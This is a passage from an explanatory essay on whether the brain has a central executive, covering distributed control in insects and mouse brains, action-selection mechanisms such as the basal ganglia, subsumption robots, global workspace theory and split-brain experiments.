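Psychologists split the executive into parts, but *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* (Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers, 2014) argues that they mostly replaced one homunculus with several. Saying that someone stopped in time because of good inhibition only redescribes what happened. In a common experiment, people press a button when they see a shape but hold back if they hear a tone. Psychologists usually attribute slow stopping to weak inhibition, but a person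 may also stop late because she was slow to notice the tone.

Verbruggen and colleagues instead divide the control of action into detecting a signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. Learned rules held in memory adjust these steps. *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* similarly replaces the central executive in Baddeley's model with three interacting components. Such theories pass the test that Buehler's reply to the regress suggested, because detecting a tone is a much smaller achievement than controlling oneself. They leave open whether some other component of the brain coordinates the steps.

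### Control without controllers

Theories of executive control usually assume that the brain has parts specialised for control, separate from the parts they control, whether they propose one executive or several. Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2017) reject this assumption in *Control without Controllers*. They grant that it is intuitive, since controlling a process is different from carrying it out, but argue that both can happen in the same place. In a distributed system, the units that do the work also regulate it, and control results from simple rules for how they interact.

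Eisenreich and colleagues draw parallels between neural systems and groups of insects and other social animals, and re-examine the evidence about executive control to see whether it fits a distributed system. Harvester ants show how such a system can regulate itself. An ant waiting in the nest becomes more likely to go out the more often it meets ants coming back with seeds. Foragers return quickly when food is plentiful, so more ants leave the nest, and fewer leave when food is scarce. The colony adjusts its effort to the food supply even though no ant knows how much food there is.

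Brains may work differently from insect colonies, which weakens this comparison as it does Dennett's comparison with termites. In addition, ants following the foraging rule respond to what they meet at the nest entrance, while a woman who skips a party in March because of an exam in June is responding to something months away. It is less obvious what simple rule among neurons would produce that.

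Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett (2021) reach a similar view through a different argument in *A new era for executive function research*. They note that attempts to locate control in particular brain regions have not led to a breakthrough in understanding how the brain regulates itself, and they propose that executive functions emerge from widely distributed processes. Slow progress is a reason to try another approach, but progress could also be slow because a central executive exists and is hard to study.

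### Frontal damage and the multiple-demand network

The oldest evidence for some centralisation comes from people with damage to the frontal lobes, behind the forehead. The best known is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an 1848 explosion that drove an iron rod through his head. Some patients with frontal damage do remarkably well on intelligence tests but can't manage their everyday lives. In the card-sorting test, they often keep following a rule after it has stopped working. Norman and Shallice's model predicts this for a brain that has lost its supervisor, because the routines remain but nothing overrides them.

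Executive control doesn't correspond exactly to the frontal lobes. Miyake and colleagues cite frontal patients who have no trouble with executive tests, and patients with damage elsewhere who do very badly on them. Some patients fail at card sorting but manage the Tower of Hanoi, and others do the reverse. This would be hard to explain if a single part handled the executive side of both tests, unless the patients differed in some other ability that only one of the tests requires.

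Brain scans of healthy people point to a network that extends beyond the frontal lobes. The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues compared brain activity during easy and hard versions of many tasks, such as mental arithmetic and remembering locations. Whenever a task got harder, activity increased in largely the same areas of the frontal lobes and the parietal lobes, which lie behind them towards the top of the head. Duncan called these areas the multiple-demand network. His group also found that the more of this network a brain injury had destroyed, the worse the person had become at solving unfamiliar problems.

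This network is the best evidence for something like a central executive, because it takes part in almost all difficult tasks and people need it to do them. *Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control* describes theories that go further, in which areas at the very front of the frontal lobes act as "apex controllers" that coordinate the whole brain under a single goal. *An integrative model of perseverative thinking*, however, divides the frontoparietal control network, which overlaps with much of this network, into two subsystems. One helps keep attention on the surroundings, while the other has closer links to regions involved in introspection.

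The multiple-demand network could be a central executive, but it could equally be a place where other parts of the brain combine their information. Either would be most active during the hardest tasks, and damage to either would impair performance, so the scans and injuries don't show which it is.

### A map of decisions in the mouse brain

Observing every part of the brain during the same task would help show which parts take part in a decision. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration, did this in mice, and *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Each mouse sat in front of a screen with its front paws on a wheel. A striped patch appeared on the left or right, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning the wheel to move the patch to the centre.

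Some patches were very faint, and on some trials there was no patch, so the mouse had to guess. It could do better than chance because 80% of patches appeared on the same side until the favoured side switched without warning. Trained mice chose correctly on 81% of all trials and on 59% of those without a patch. They needed about five to ten trials to adjust after a switch.

Twelve laboratories inserted 699 probes into the brains of 139 mice. The map combines recordings from different mice, because no mouse had its whole brain recorded. The probes picked up 621,733 units. Of these, 75,708 were clearly individual neurons, and many of the others were clusters of neurons that the researchers could not separate. The recordings covered 279 brain regions, and the main analyses used the 201 with enough data.

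The researchers looked for signs of the choice in the tenth of a second before the wheel began to move. About 4% of neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse was going to turn, even after allowing for the position of the patch and the side it had recently favoured. These neurons were in the cortex, the basal ganglia, the thalamus, the midbrain, the hindbrain and the cerebellum. Some of the strongest signals came from the midbrain and hindbrain, where few people would look for an executive, while many areas of the cortex had relatively weak signals. Some of the earliest signals appeared at almost the same time in the thalamus and the cortex. Other information was even more widespread. The researchers could use activity in 163 of the 201 regions to work out the speed of the wheel, and activity in nearly all of them to work out whether the mouse had received a reward.

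Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. That is right if serving a behaviour means carrying information about it. But they also say the data can't determine whether the different systems make specific contributions to the decision, so a limited set of systems could still be making it.

This is because a choice can leave traces in many places after one part has made it. Suppose the planner in the purchasing system picks a supplier and emails its decision to the searcher, the checker and the payer. An investigator could then learn from any of their inboxes who will get the order, although the planner alone decided. Similarly, when a brain commands a movement, it also sends copies of the command to other regions, which helps it discount sensations that the movement causes. Meshulam and colleagues accept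 that some of the choice signals they found may be such copies.

The task is also a poor test of a supervisor like Norman and Shallice's. In their model, a well-practised action mostly runs as a routine, and the mice had practised over many sessions. They had little need for a supervisor except to notice when the favoured side had switched. A mouse turning a wheel for water may also use its brain differently from a person planning a holiday.

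### How to tell a controller from a copy

Researchers can find out what a region contributes by interfering with it. They can switch off its neurons just before a choice, or stimulate those that normally signal "left" when the mouse is about to turn right. The results should depend on the region's role, roughly as follows:

| Role of the region | Effect of switching it off | Effect of pushing its signal towards "left" |
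|---|---|---|
| It receives a copy of the choice | Choices stay the same | Choices stay the same |
| It passes the choice on to the muscles | The mouse moves badly or not at all, but other regions still signal a choice | The mouse turns left, although other regions signal "right" until it moves |
| It is an executive controller | Other regions no longer signal a consistent choice | Other regions change to "left", and the mouse turns left |
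| It is one of many parts that settle the choice together | Choices become somewhat worse or lean to one side | The mouse turns left more often, but clear evidence for "right" can still win |

Switching a region off is the less reliable way to test whether it makes a decision. If nothing changes, other regions may have taken over its work. If the behaviour breaks down, the region may have supplied something the decision needed without making the decision itself. Altering its signal is more informative because it tests whether the signal affects which option wins, much like moving the ship's marker on Ismael's map to see whether the ship changes course.

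Such experiments have given mixed results. Meshulam and colleagues cite some studies in which silencing regions that seemed to be involved in a decision had little effect on behaviour, and others in which regions below the cortex had a causal role in choices. *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex* (Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues, 2025) reports on rats without a frontal region that is a natural candidate for a controller. If cognitive control can survive the loss of that region, the region is not an indispensable executive, at least in rats. *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* (Marche, Trudel and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit for flexible behaviour in macaques that is distributed but has specialised parts, which fits neither a single executive nor a collection of interchangeable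 parts.

Miyake and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment that used magnetic pulses through the skull to interfere with brain activity in volunteers who were trying to say numbers in a random order. Pulses over part of the left frontal lobe made them slip into ordinary counting more often, but didn't change how long they waited before repeating a number. The region apparently helped suppress the habit of counting but didn't control the whole task.

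According to Badre's *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, it is unresolved whether the brain has one executive controller, many or none. Control may also be a matter of degree. Zhou's *Neural dynamics of cognitive control* (2025) discusses a mathematical theory that predicts graded amounts of control across brain regions, instead of dividing them into controllers and controlled. That fits the human evidence better than either a single controller or evenly spread control. Injuries to some frontal and parietal regions disrupt unfamiliar and difficult tasks far more than injuries elsewhere do. But no region has proved necessary for all executive functions, and even the multiple-demand network may be combining information for other parts of the brain without controlling them.

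## How can separate modules settle on one action?

Whether or not the brain has an executive, a body can make only one set of movements at a time, so something has to determine which. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, describe this as a selection problem, which arises whenever two or more systems compete for a resource they can't share. Their example is a simplified animal that can feed, drink or flee, but only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, meaning its urgency at that moment. The salience of feeding depends on external conditions, such as nearby food, and internal ones, such as how much energy the animal has left.

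A good mechanism for choosing between behaviours has to do more than pick the most urgent one. A behaviour that is only slightly more urgent than its rivals should still win quickly and completely, because an animal that half flees and half drinks does neither properly. The winner should also keep control for a while. Otherwise an animal that is about equally hungry and thirsty will take a bite, become slightly more thirsty than hungry, walk to the stream, take a sip and walk back again, which Redgrave and colleagues call dithering. But even a faint sign of a predator must be able to interrupt a meal.

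### Mutual inhibition

Modules could race each other. In the race model, which *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* describes as the oldest of its kind, evidence for each action builds up separately, and the first action to reach a threshold wins. But if two actions reach the threshold at almost the same time, the animal starts both, or the second overwrites the first.

Separate modules can settle on one action through mutual inhibition, in which each module suppresses all the others, and does so more strongly the more active it is. The modules share only their levels of activity, so the drinking module receives no information about why the feeding module is active.

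For example, suppose the feeding module would have an activity of 10 if left alone, and the drinking module 8. If each reduces the other's activity by half of its own, they settle at 8 and 4, since 10 − 4/2 = 8 and 8 − 8/2 = 4. The gap has grown from 2 to 4, but drinking is still active. If each instead reduces the other's activity by all of its own, feeding settles at 10 and drinking at 0, so only feeding is active.

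Stronger inhibition also prevents dithering. Suppose each module reduces the other's activity by 1.5 times its own, and the animal is already drinking, with the drinking module's activity at 8. Drinking then suppresses feeding by 12, which is more than feeding's 10, so the animal keeps drinking even though it is slightly more hungry than thirsty. It switches to feeding once the drinking module's activity drops below about 6.7.

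If a module in such a network becomes inactive, the animal loses the behaviour it controls, and the other modules compete as before. A module stuck at full activity does much more harm because it suppresses all the others.

Redgrave and colleagues note that networks of this kind are widespread in nervous systems, but doubt that one could settle conflicts between systems scattered across the whole brain, because it would need too much wiring. Each of n modules needs a link to each of the n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) links. If the modules instead compete through a central switch, each needs only one link to the switch and one back, which makes 2n links.

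| Competing modules (n) | Links with mutual inhibition, n(n − 1) | Links with a central switch, 2n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

With three modules, the switch needs as many links as mutual inhibition, but the difference grows quickly as modules are added. Adding one module to a network of 100 takes 200 new links with mutual inhibition and two with a switch. Nerve connections use energy, so evolution should favour the arrangement with fewer links if both work equally well. A separate switch also makes it easier to change one behaviour without accidentally changing how the system chooses among the others.

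The count overstates how many links a switch saves if some modules don't compete with each other. People can walk and chew gum at the same time because the two actions use different muscles. If 100 modules formed ten groups of ten and competed only within their group, mutual inhibition would take 900 links instead of 9,900. That is still more than the 200 a switch would take, but the case for a switch is strongest where many distant systems compete for the same muscles.

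### A central switch

Redgrave and colleagues propose that vertebrates have such a switch in the basal ganglia, a set of connected structures deep in the brain. The recordings from mice showed signs of the coming choice in these structures, as well as in other regions.

On this account, a module sends its movement command directly to the brain's motor areas and a copy to the basal ganglia. The command has no effect at first, because the output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the motor areas. The basal ganglia compare the copies from different modules and lift the inhibition only for the strongest command, which allows that module's original command to produce the movement.

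To compare feeding with fleeing, the switch needs a common measure. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the pattern of firing in a group of neurons could specify an action, while the total amount of firing gives its urgency. The switch would then need to compare only the amounts. *A whole-task brain model of associative recognition* uses a simple version, in which the connections into the basal ganglia turn the current state of the cortex into one number for each possible action, based on how well the action suits the situation. The basal ganglia then select the action with the highest number.

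A switch like this ranks numbers without planning or understanding anything. If fleeing gets 0.9 and feeding 0.6, the animal flees, but the switch has no information about what a predator is or where the animal will end up. That knowledge is in the modules and in the connections that produce the numbers. Ranking numbers is also much simpler than what a full decision-maker does, so the switch doesn't start a homunculus regress.

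Experiments with rats support this division of labour. When researchers used drugs to keep the brake released for movements of the head and mouth, the rats turned towards anything that touched their whiskers and tried to bite it, no matter how often they were touched. Yet they had no trouble coordinating the head and mouth to find and bite a moving object. The skill must therefore lie outside the basal ganglia, which normally determine whether the rat uses it. Rats without most of their forebrain can still eat, groom and defend themselves, but damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously disrupts these behaviours.

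The opposite failure leaves the brake on for every command, so the animal barely moves unless something particularly striking happens. Redgrave and colleagues point out that people with Parkinson's disease have a similar difficulty in releasing the brake. The switch saves many links, but a fault in it can affect everything the animal does.

The proposal rests largely on a match between the anatomy and the job of selecting actions, and people who look for a match may find one too easily. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* is useful evidence because it fitted its model only to biological data, such as the strength of connections, without assuming that the circuit should select actions. The model still selected them, so the circuit is capable of selection, although it may also do other things.

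Redgrave and colleagues expect selection to occur throughout the brain, not only in the basal ganglia, and much of it without a switch. They also suggest that mutual inhibition operates inside the basal ganglia. If so, distant parts of the brain send their bids to one place, where they can compete over short connections. The basal ganglia would then be a network of competing parts, even though they look from outside like a single part making a choice.

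### Layers without a model of the world

Robot builders also faced the selection problem, and for a long time they relied on a planner. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that robots up to the mid-1980s built a model of the world from their sensors, worked out a plan and then carried it out. Planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime. When a step went wrong, the robot often continued with the rest of the plan, and researchers had to run after it to press the emergency stop.

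*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) introduced Rodney Brooks's design, later known as the subsumption architecture, which replaces the planner with layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces one ability, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering about. A higher layer can suppress a lower layer's output and substitute its own, but a lower layer can't do this to a higher one. The modules exchange small messages over fixed wires and have no shared map.

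Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, explains how a creature made of separate modules can seem to choose between goals. He imagines an insect that feeds on sugar among slow predators. It wanders until it senses sugar, feeds until a predator comes too close, and stops when an object looms. It never compares these goals. Its designer has already decided which signals override others, and its surroundings determine which signals arise.

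If the wandering layer breaks down, the robot can still avoid obstacles because the lower layers keep working. A higher layer that keeps sending the wrong output is more dangerous, because the layers below cannot overrule it.

These robots moved around laboratories much faster than their predecessors. The most ambitious, Herbert, fetched soda cans in an office, but Gat found no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake. As of 1998, no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Gat quotes an engineer named Hartley, who found that the layers interfered with each other's inner workings, so a small change to a low layer could mean redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that a low layer sometimes ought to override a higher one, which a fixed ranking does not allow.

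Kirsh objects that some tasks depend on information that isn't there to perceive. He accepts that much behaviour works without stored concepts. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can just look for a piece that fits, because no correct piece will cause trouble later. But someone making tea for guests has to know how many are coming, whether there are enough cups, and how to load the tray so that she can carry it safely to the parlour. She can't see all this in the kitchen, so she must remember and reason. Similarly, a person who hears that a friend has broken his legs will look out for someone on crutches, but a creature that can only react to what it sees can't use such news.

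Kirsh also criticises what he calls the refrigerator model of desire, in which a creature opens the door and its strongest desire determines what it picks from whatever is there. He thinks an agent with many desires has to weigh them against each other, not just rank them by strength. For example, a person may turn down an unappetising breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, after considering taste, comfort and diet. This is also a problem for a central switch, unless some earlier process has combined these considerations into each bid. Redgrave and colleagues leave room for such a process, since they allow context and learning to change a bid's salience.

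His argument shows that an agent needs stored knowledge that it can combine in new ways. It doesn't show that one part has to hold all of this knowledge or command the others, and the designs that followed combined stored knowledge in new ways without such a part.

By about 1991, at least three groups had arrived at similar hybrids with three layers. Gat calls them the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator:

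- The controller runs fast loops between sensors and motors, such as following a wall, and stores as little as possible.
- The sequencer chooses which loop to run and remembers what has happened so far.
- The deliberator does slow work, such as planning, that involves predictions about the future.

Memory helps, for instance, when a robot's sonar pulse bounces off a wall at an angle and never returns. A robot that only reacts will act as if the way is clear and may hit the wall, while one that remembers the wall can infer that it is probably still there. Gat also requires the controller's loops to detect their own failures, so that the other layers can try something else.

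In one version, the sequencer carried out plans supplied by the planning layer. In Gat's own version, ATLANTIS, the sequencer instead controlled the planner, so the plans were more like advice than orders, even though the planner looked furthest ahead.

### A quorum with stop signals

A honeybee swarm chooses a new home without a planner or a fixed ranking. In spring, several thousand workers leave their hive with the queen and hang in a cluster nearby. Several hundred of the oldest bees then scout for sites. Each scout that finds a good site advertises it with a waggle dance, which recruits other scouts to visit. When enough scouts (a quorum) support one site, the swarm prepares to fly there.

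Dances alone could leave the swarm divided between two good sites. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) looked for something that would break such a tie. They knew that bees in a hive sometimes butt a dancer with the head while buzzing briefly, and that the dancer stops dancing after enough of these stop signals. They found that scouts looking for a home also send these signals, and that dancers who received them quit, on average, about 36 seconds after the first one.

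The researchers then took two swarms, one after the other, to an island without natural nesting holes and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts from one box with pink paint and scouts from the other with yellow, and recorded who butted whom. While the swarms were deciding, 213 of the 237 stop signals for which the colours were known came from scouts that had visited the box the dancer was not advertising. After the decision, such scouts delivered 185 of 395, about what one would expect if the bees no longer cared which site a dancer was advertising.

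In two further swarms that had only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. We would expect this if scouts use the signal mainly against a rival site. The experiments are small, and nobody knows how a scout recognises a rival's dance, but the difference between the two phases is hard to explain otherwise.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how stop signals break a tie. Suppose 52 scouts dance for site A and 48 for an equally good site B. A stop signal requires one bee from each side to meet, so suppose that each side silences the same number of the other's dancers, 25 per round. That leaves 27 dancers for A and 23 for B. The 50 silenced bees then follow the remaining dances and split in the same proportion, which makes 54 for A and 46 for B. The lead doubles each round until B has fewer than 25 dancers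 left, and the next round silences all of them:

| Round | Dancers for A | Dancers for B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 52 | 48 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 2 | 58 | 42 |
| 3 | 66 | 34 |
| 4 | 82 | 18 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 |

To shift the balance between the sites, bees have to direct their signals at dancers for the other site. If they butted dancers regardless of site, the same 50 signals would silence about 26 of A's dancers and 24 of B's. The remaining 26 and 24 would recruit in the same proportion as before, so the ratio would stay at 52 to 48.

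In a real swarm, scouts keep finding both sites on their own, which pulls the numbers back towards a tie, and scouts for rival sites meet less often as one side shrinks. In the mathematical model that Seeley and colleagues built from their observations, a tie between two equal sites persists if stop signals are too rare. Once the signals are frequent enough, the swarm settles on one of the two at random. If one site is sufficiently better, the swarm should choose it.

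Losing a single scout hardly affects the swarm, because other scouts do the same job. But if the stop signals failed, the swarm might never leave, or might split in the air as scouts tried to lead it to two places.

The scouts signal to each other with dances and buzzes, so no bee has to compare the two sites for the whole swarm or count how many scouts support each one. A bee may not even need to know why a dance should end. Stop signals also curb dances that advertise food, and *Hive Minded* reports that the bees that sent them probably hadn't found out for themselves that the food had changed.

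Seeley and colleagues liken this to models of decisions in primate brains, in which groups of neurons gather evidence for different options and suppress one another until one group passes a threshold. Groups of bees in the swarm also suppress one another, but bees can switch groups and have no fixed connections between them.

### Broadcast

The bids in a switch and the buzzes in a swarm carry little information, and modules sometimes need more information about each other's results. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988), explains how they might get it. Baars took the idea partly from early AI programs for understanding speech, whose specialised parts read from and wrote on a shared "blackboard".

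Baars proposed that the brain's many specialised processes work side by side, mostly unconsciously, and compete to place their information in a workspace. The workspace holds only one coherent content at a time, but that content is available to processes all over the brain. In his account, the workspace's contents are what a person is conscious of.

For example, a woman reading on the sofa may notice a smell of burning. Once the smell wins the competition, her memory can supply the fact that she put bread in the oven, her language system can produce a warning to the children, and her motor system can prepare to get up. Each process uses the information in its own way, without being told what to do. The woman still has to select an action, perhaps through a switch like the basal ganglia.

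The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed a version of the theory for the brain. In their account, the workspace consists of neurons with long connections, which are especially numerous in the frontal and parietal lobes. Information enters the workspace when the activity representing it becomes strong enough to sustain itself through these connections and block competing activity. Dehaene calls this moment ignition. If the multiple-demand network combines information for other parts of the brain without directing them, it could well be part of such a workspace.

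Much of the evidence comes from comparing what people notice with what they miss. In 2001, Dehaene and his colleagues flashed words for about a thirtieth of a second, some of them hidden by patterns shown just before and after. People couldn't report the hidden words, but those words still activated brain regions involved in reading. Visible words produced much stronger activity, which spread to the parietal and frontal lobes.

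In a 2005 study by Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene, people often missed a word because they had just been attending to something else. Early brain responses were the same for seen and missed words. The responses diverged at about 270 milliseconds, and several later ones appeared only for seen words. The theory predicts this kind of sudden split.

But people in such experiments also have to report what they saw, and frontal activity may reflect the reporting. Stefan Frässle and colleagues tested this in 2014 by showing a different image to each eye, which makes perception alternate between the images. Frontal regions were active when people pressed buttons to report each change, but much of that activity disappeared when the researchers inferred the changes from people's eyes instead.

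In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a test of workspace theory and a rival theory, based on predictions that supporters of both had agreed in advance. The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people looking at pictures. Frontal areas carried some information about what people saw, as workspace theory predicts, but not about every feature they were conscious of. Workspace theory also predicts a second ignition when a picture disappears, and this was generally absent. The results don't favour the rival theory, which also failed some of its tests, but they do count against the claim that everything conscious passes through a frontal workspace.

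These disputes concern consciousness, and the brain might use broadcasting to coordinate its parts even if Baars and Dehaene are wrong about consciousness. Some independent evidence suggests limited capacity. When people have to respond differently to two signals in quick succession, they usually delay the second response until they have dealt with the first signal. A workspace with room for only one content would explain this delay, but so would a central switch that handles one choice at a time.

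If the theory is right, a brain that loses one module loses what that module contributed, while damage to the long connections leaves modules working but cut off, somewhat like the regions that processed the hidden words. A false alarm that gets into the workspace does wider harm because every module receives it.

### From command to interaction

None of the five mechanisms needs a part that understands the whole situation, but some are closer to central command than others. The central switch is the closest, because every bid passes through one part that can block any action. In layered control, higher layers overrule lower ones, but no layer receives all the information. A workspace brings information together in one channel without issuing commands. Mutual inhibition has no common channel, only fixed links between parts of equal rank. The swarm, like the termite colony, is closest to pure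 interaction, because its members are interchangeable and influence one another through chance meetings.

This order concerns selection, and knowledge and aims can be arranged quite differently:

| Mechanism | Where selection happens | Where the knowledge is | What gives an option its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central switch | In one part | In the modules and their connections to the switch | Urgency, adjusted by context and learning |
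| Layered control | Where one layer's wires override another's | In each layer, for its own task | The designer's ranking |
| Broadcast | At the entrance to the workspace | In the modules, with one content available to all | The strength of the signal and the attention it gets |
| Mutual inhibition | In the links between modules | In each module | The module's own activity |
| Quorum with stop signals | In meetings between scouts | Among the scouts that have visited each site | The number of scouts recruited |

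In the purchasing system, for example, a central switch could take the planner's place. Suppose five searchers each cover one supplier and score that supplier's best offer from 0 to 100, and the switch forwards the offer with the highest score to the checker. Every order now depends on the switch, and the office manager can stop all purchases by turning it off. But if she wants sturdier chairs instead of cheaper ones, she has to change how the searchers calculate their scores, because the switch only compares those scores.

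## What happens to agency when the parts are barely connected?

All the mechanisms for settling on one action depend on links between modules, such as nerve fibres or meetings between bees. Researchers can investigate how much connection an agent needs by studying one that has lost most of these links. Surgeons have created such cases by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the human brain. Octopuses are a natural comparison, because their arms do much of their own sensing and moving.

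### The split-brain experiments

The corpus callosum is a thick bundle of nerve fibres between the left and right hemispheres. Epileptic seizures can spread across it, so surgeons sometimes cut it when drugs don't help. They leave the connections deep in the brain intact. Patients say they feel unchanged, and they seem ordinary to the people around them, according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about what the operation does to consciousness.

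In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga showed that the operation had an effect. Each hemisphere receives visual signals from the opposite side of the visual field and touch signals from the opposite hand, which it also controls. If a patient stares at a dot while a picture flashes to one side of it, too briefly for her eyes to turn, only the opposite hemisphere receives the picture. In most people, only the left hemisphere produces speech.

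Patients easily named pictures that appeared on the right. When a picture appeared on the left, they usually said they had seen nothing, yet their left hand could pick out the matching object. Touch gave similar results. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, describes a patient who holds a comb in the left hand with eyes closed. The patient can't say what it is but will run it through their hair when asked to use it.

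The patients could see what their left hand was doing but couldn't say why. One of them, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and didn't know why he had drawn it. Others gave a reason. In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When he then chose from a set of pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, so he connected the shovel to the chicken instead.

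*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent case, in which a patient called TJ tried to copy patterns with coloured cubes. With her right hand, she couldn't even form a square out of four cubes, and she said something was wrong with her vision. With her left hand, she then copied five of six patterns correctly.

These patients behaved somewhat like the ship in Dennett's model, whose self-description produces reports but doesn't steer the ship. Their behavior shows that a person can sincerely explain an action without access to its cause. But the experimenters hid the cause from the speaking hemisphere, so the patients' behavior doesn't establish that people usually make up their explanations afterwards.

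Joe also took part in a guessing game that looks like a conversation between two people. The experimenters flashed a digit on the left, Joe guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he guessed correctly. But De Haan and colleagues point out that he may have known the digit all along and used the game to find the word for it.

### One agent with divided perception?

Exceptions to the classic results appeared early. Most patients can't tell whether a shape on the left matches one on the right, but they can tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended. They can also tell whether two dots seem to move when flashed one after the other on opposite sides.

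Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients with a completely cut corpus callosum, confirmed by scans. The patients saw stimuli on either side and responded with the left hand, the right hand or the voice. Whichever way they responded, they noticed stimuli anywhere in the visual field and reported their location, orientation and identity well above chance. This was also true when they were confident of their answers, which the researchers took as a sign of conscious perception. These results conflict with the classic account, on which a stimulus on the left should be available only to the left hand. But the patients could not compare stimuli across the two sides.

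One split-brain patient was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left, and better at matching them to words when they appeared on the right. De Haan and colleagues stress that this pattern was the same however he answered. If one agent controlled the left hand and another the voice, he should have answered better with his left hand when pictures appeared on the left, and better by speaking when they appeared on the right. Pinto, Neville and colleagues conclude that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

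In a later study, *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues report that a patient did badly at matching stimuli across the two sides but felt confident in his answers. He could combine the two sides when he went step by step. They interpret this as a split in automatic processing but not in conscious processing. But going step by step also gives the hemispheres more time to exchange information by some other route, so the result doesn't settle whether there is one perceiver.

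### Cues through the body

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Unifying control over the body* that two separate conscious systems could produce the same results by cueing each other. One hemisphere can start a small movement of the eyes or face that gives the other hemisphere information about what the first has seen, and an observer might not notice it. Patients have had years to learn such tricks, and they need them in daily life, for example to avoid an obstacle that appears on one side.

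The best example is a patient called LB, who could say which number from 2 to 9 had appeared on his left, but took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out". His left hemisphere apparently did the counting, and some signal from the right hemisphere marked when to stop. Nobody knows whether the signal was a slight muscle movement or travelled through connections deep in the brain.

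A signal like this can be very simple because both hemispheres have the same list of numbers. Three yes-or-no answers can pick out one of eight numbers, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. LB's method is less efficient, but each step still requires only a signal to stop or continue. Identifying an object from a list of 10,000 would take up to fourteen yes-or-no answers, and both hemispheres would have to use the same list. Cueing therefore works best when the experimenter offers only a few options.

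Cueing should also take time. When LB and another patient had to say which of two numbers had appeared, they took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer to answer for numbers on the left. Johnson (1980) found similar delays in patients for everything except faces, whereas people without the operation were equally fast on both sides. Pinto, Neville and colleagues found no significant difference in reaction time when patients located stimuli by hand. But Volz and colleagues note that Pinto's team reported no reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers, where a delay would be most informative.

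The two groups also disagree about what the 2017 results were. Volz and colleagues say that information about a stimulus's location crossed between the hemispheres but information about its identity did not, which is what they would expect if patients relied on cues. The 2017 paper reports that patients identified stimuli at above-chance rates with every kind of response. The joint review concludes that patients can detect and locate stimuli throughout the visual field, but finds only some evidence that more detailed information crosses.

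There are other possible explanations besides cueing. Connections deep in the brain could carry rough information about location between the hemispheres, and *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient in whom some brain networks still spanned both hemispheres after a complete cut. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, which may be enough for pointing. In one experiment, a patient called JW saw "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. Both hemispheres seem to have contributed to the drawing, but the two words were not combined to produce a sausage in a bun. One hand can therefore carry out a single action without the parts that control it sharing their information.

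### One centimetre of fibres

If cues and deep connections can do so much, leaving a small part of the corpus callosum intact might make a large difference. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, compared patients with complete and partial cuts. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that four patients had a complete cut, one still had about 62% of the structure, and one, BT, had about 10%. BT's surgeon had planned a complete cut but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, which left about a centimetre at the back.

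The researchers scanned the patients at rest and measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. In the patients with complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was largely unsynchronised. In both patients with partial cuts, the hemispheres were about as synchronised as in 100 healthy adults. This was surprising because the back of the corpus callosum is thought to carry mainly visual information, so BT should have been able to combine what he saw on both sides, but not what he felt with both hands.

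Bekir and colleagues tested BT and three patients with complete cuts at the bedside. In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient indicated the place on the same hand or the matching place on the other. In another, patients named objects by touch.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Touch located on the same hand | Touch located on the other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
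|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Complete cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Complete cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
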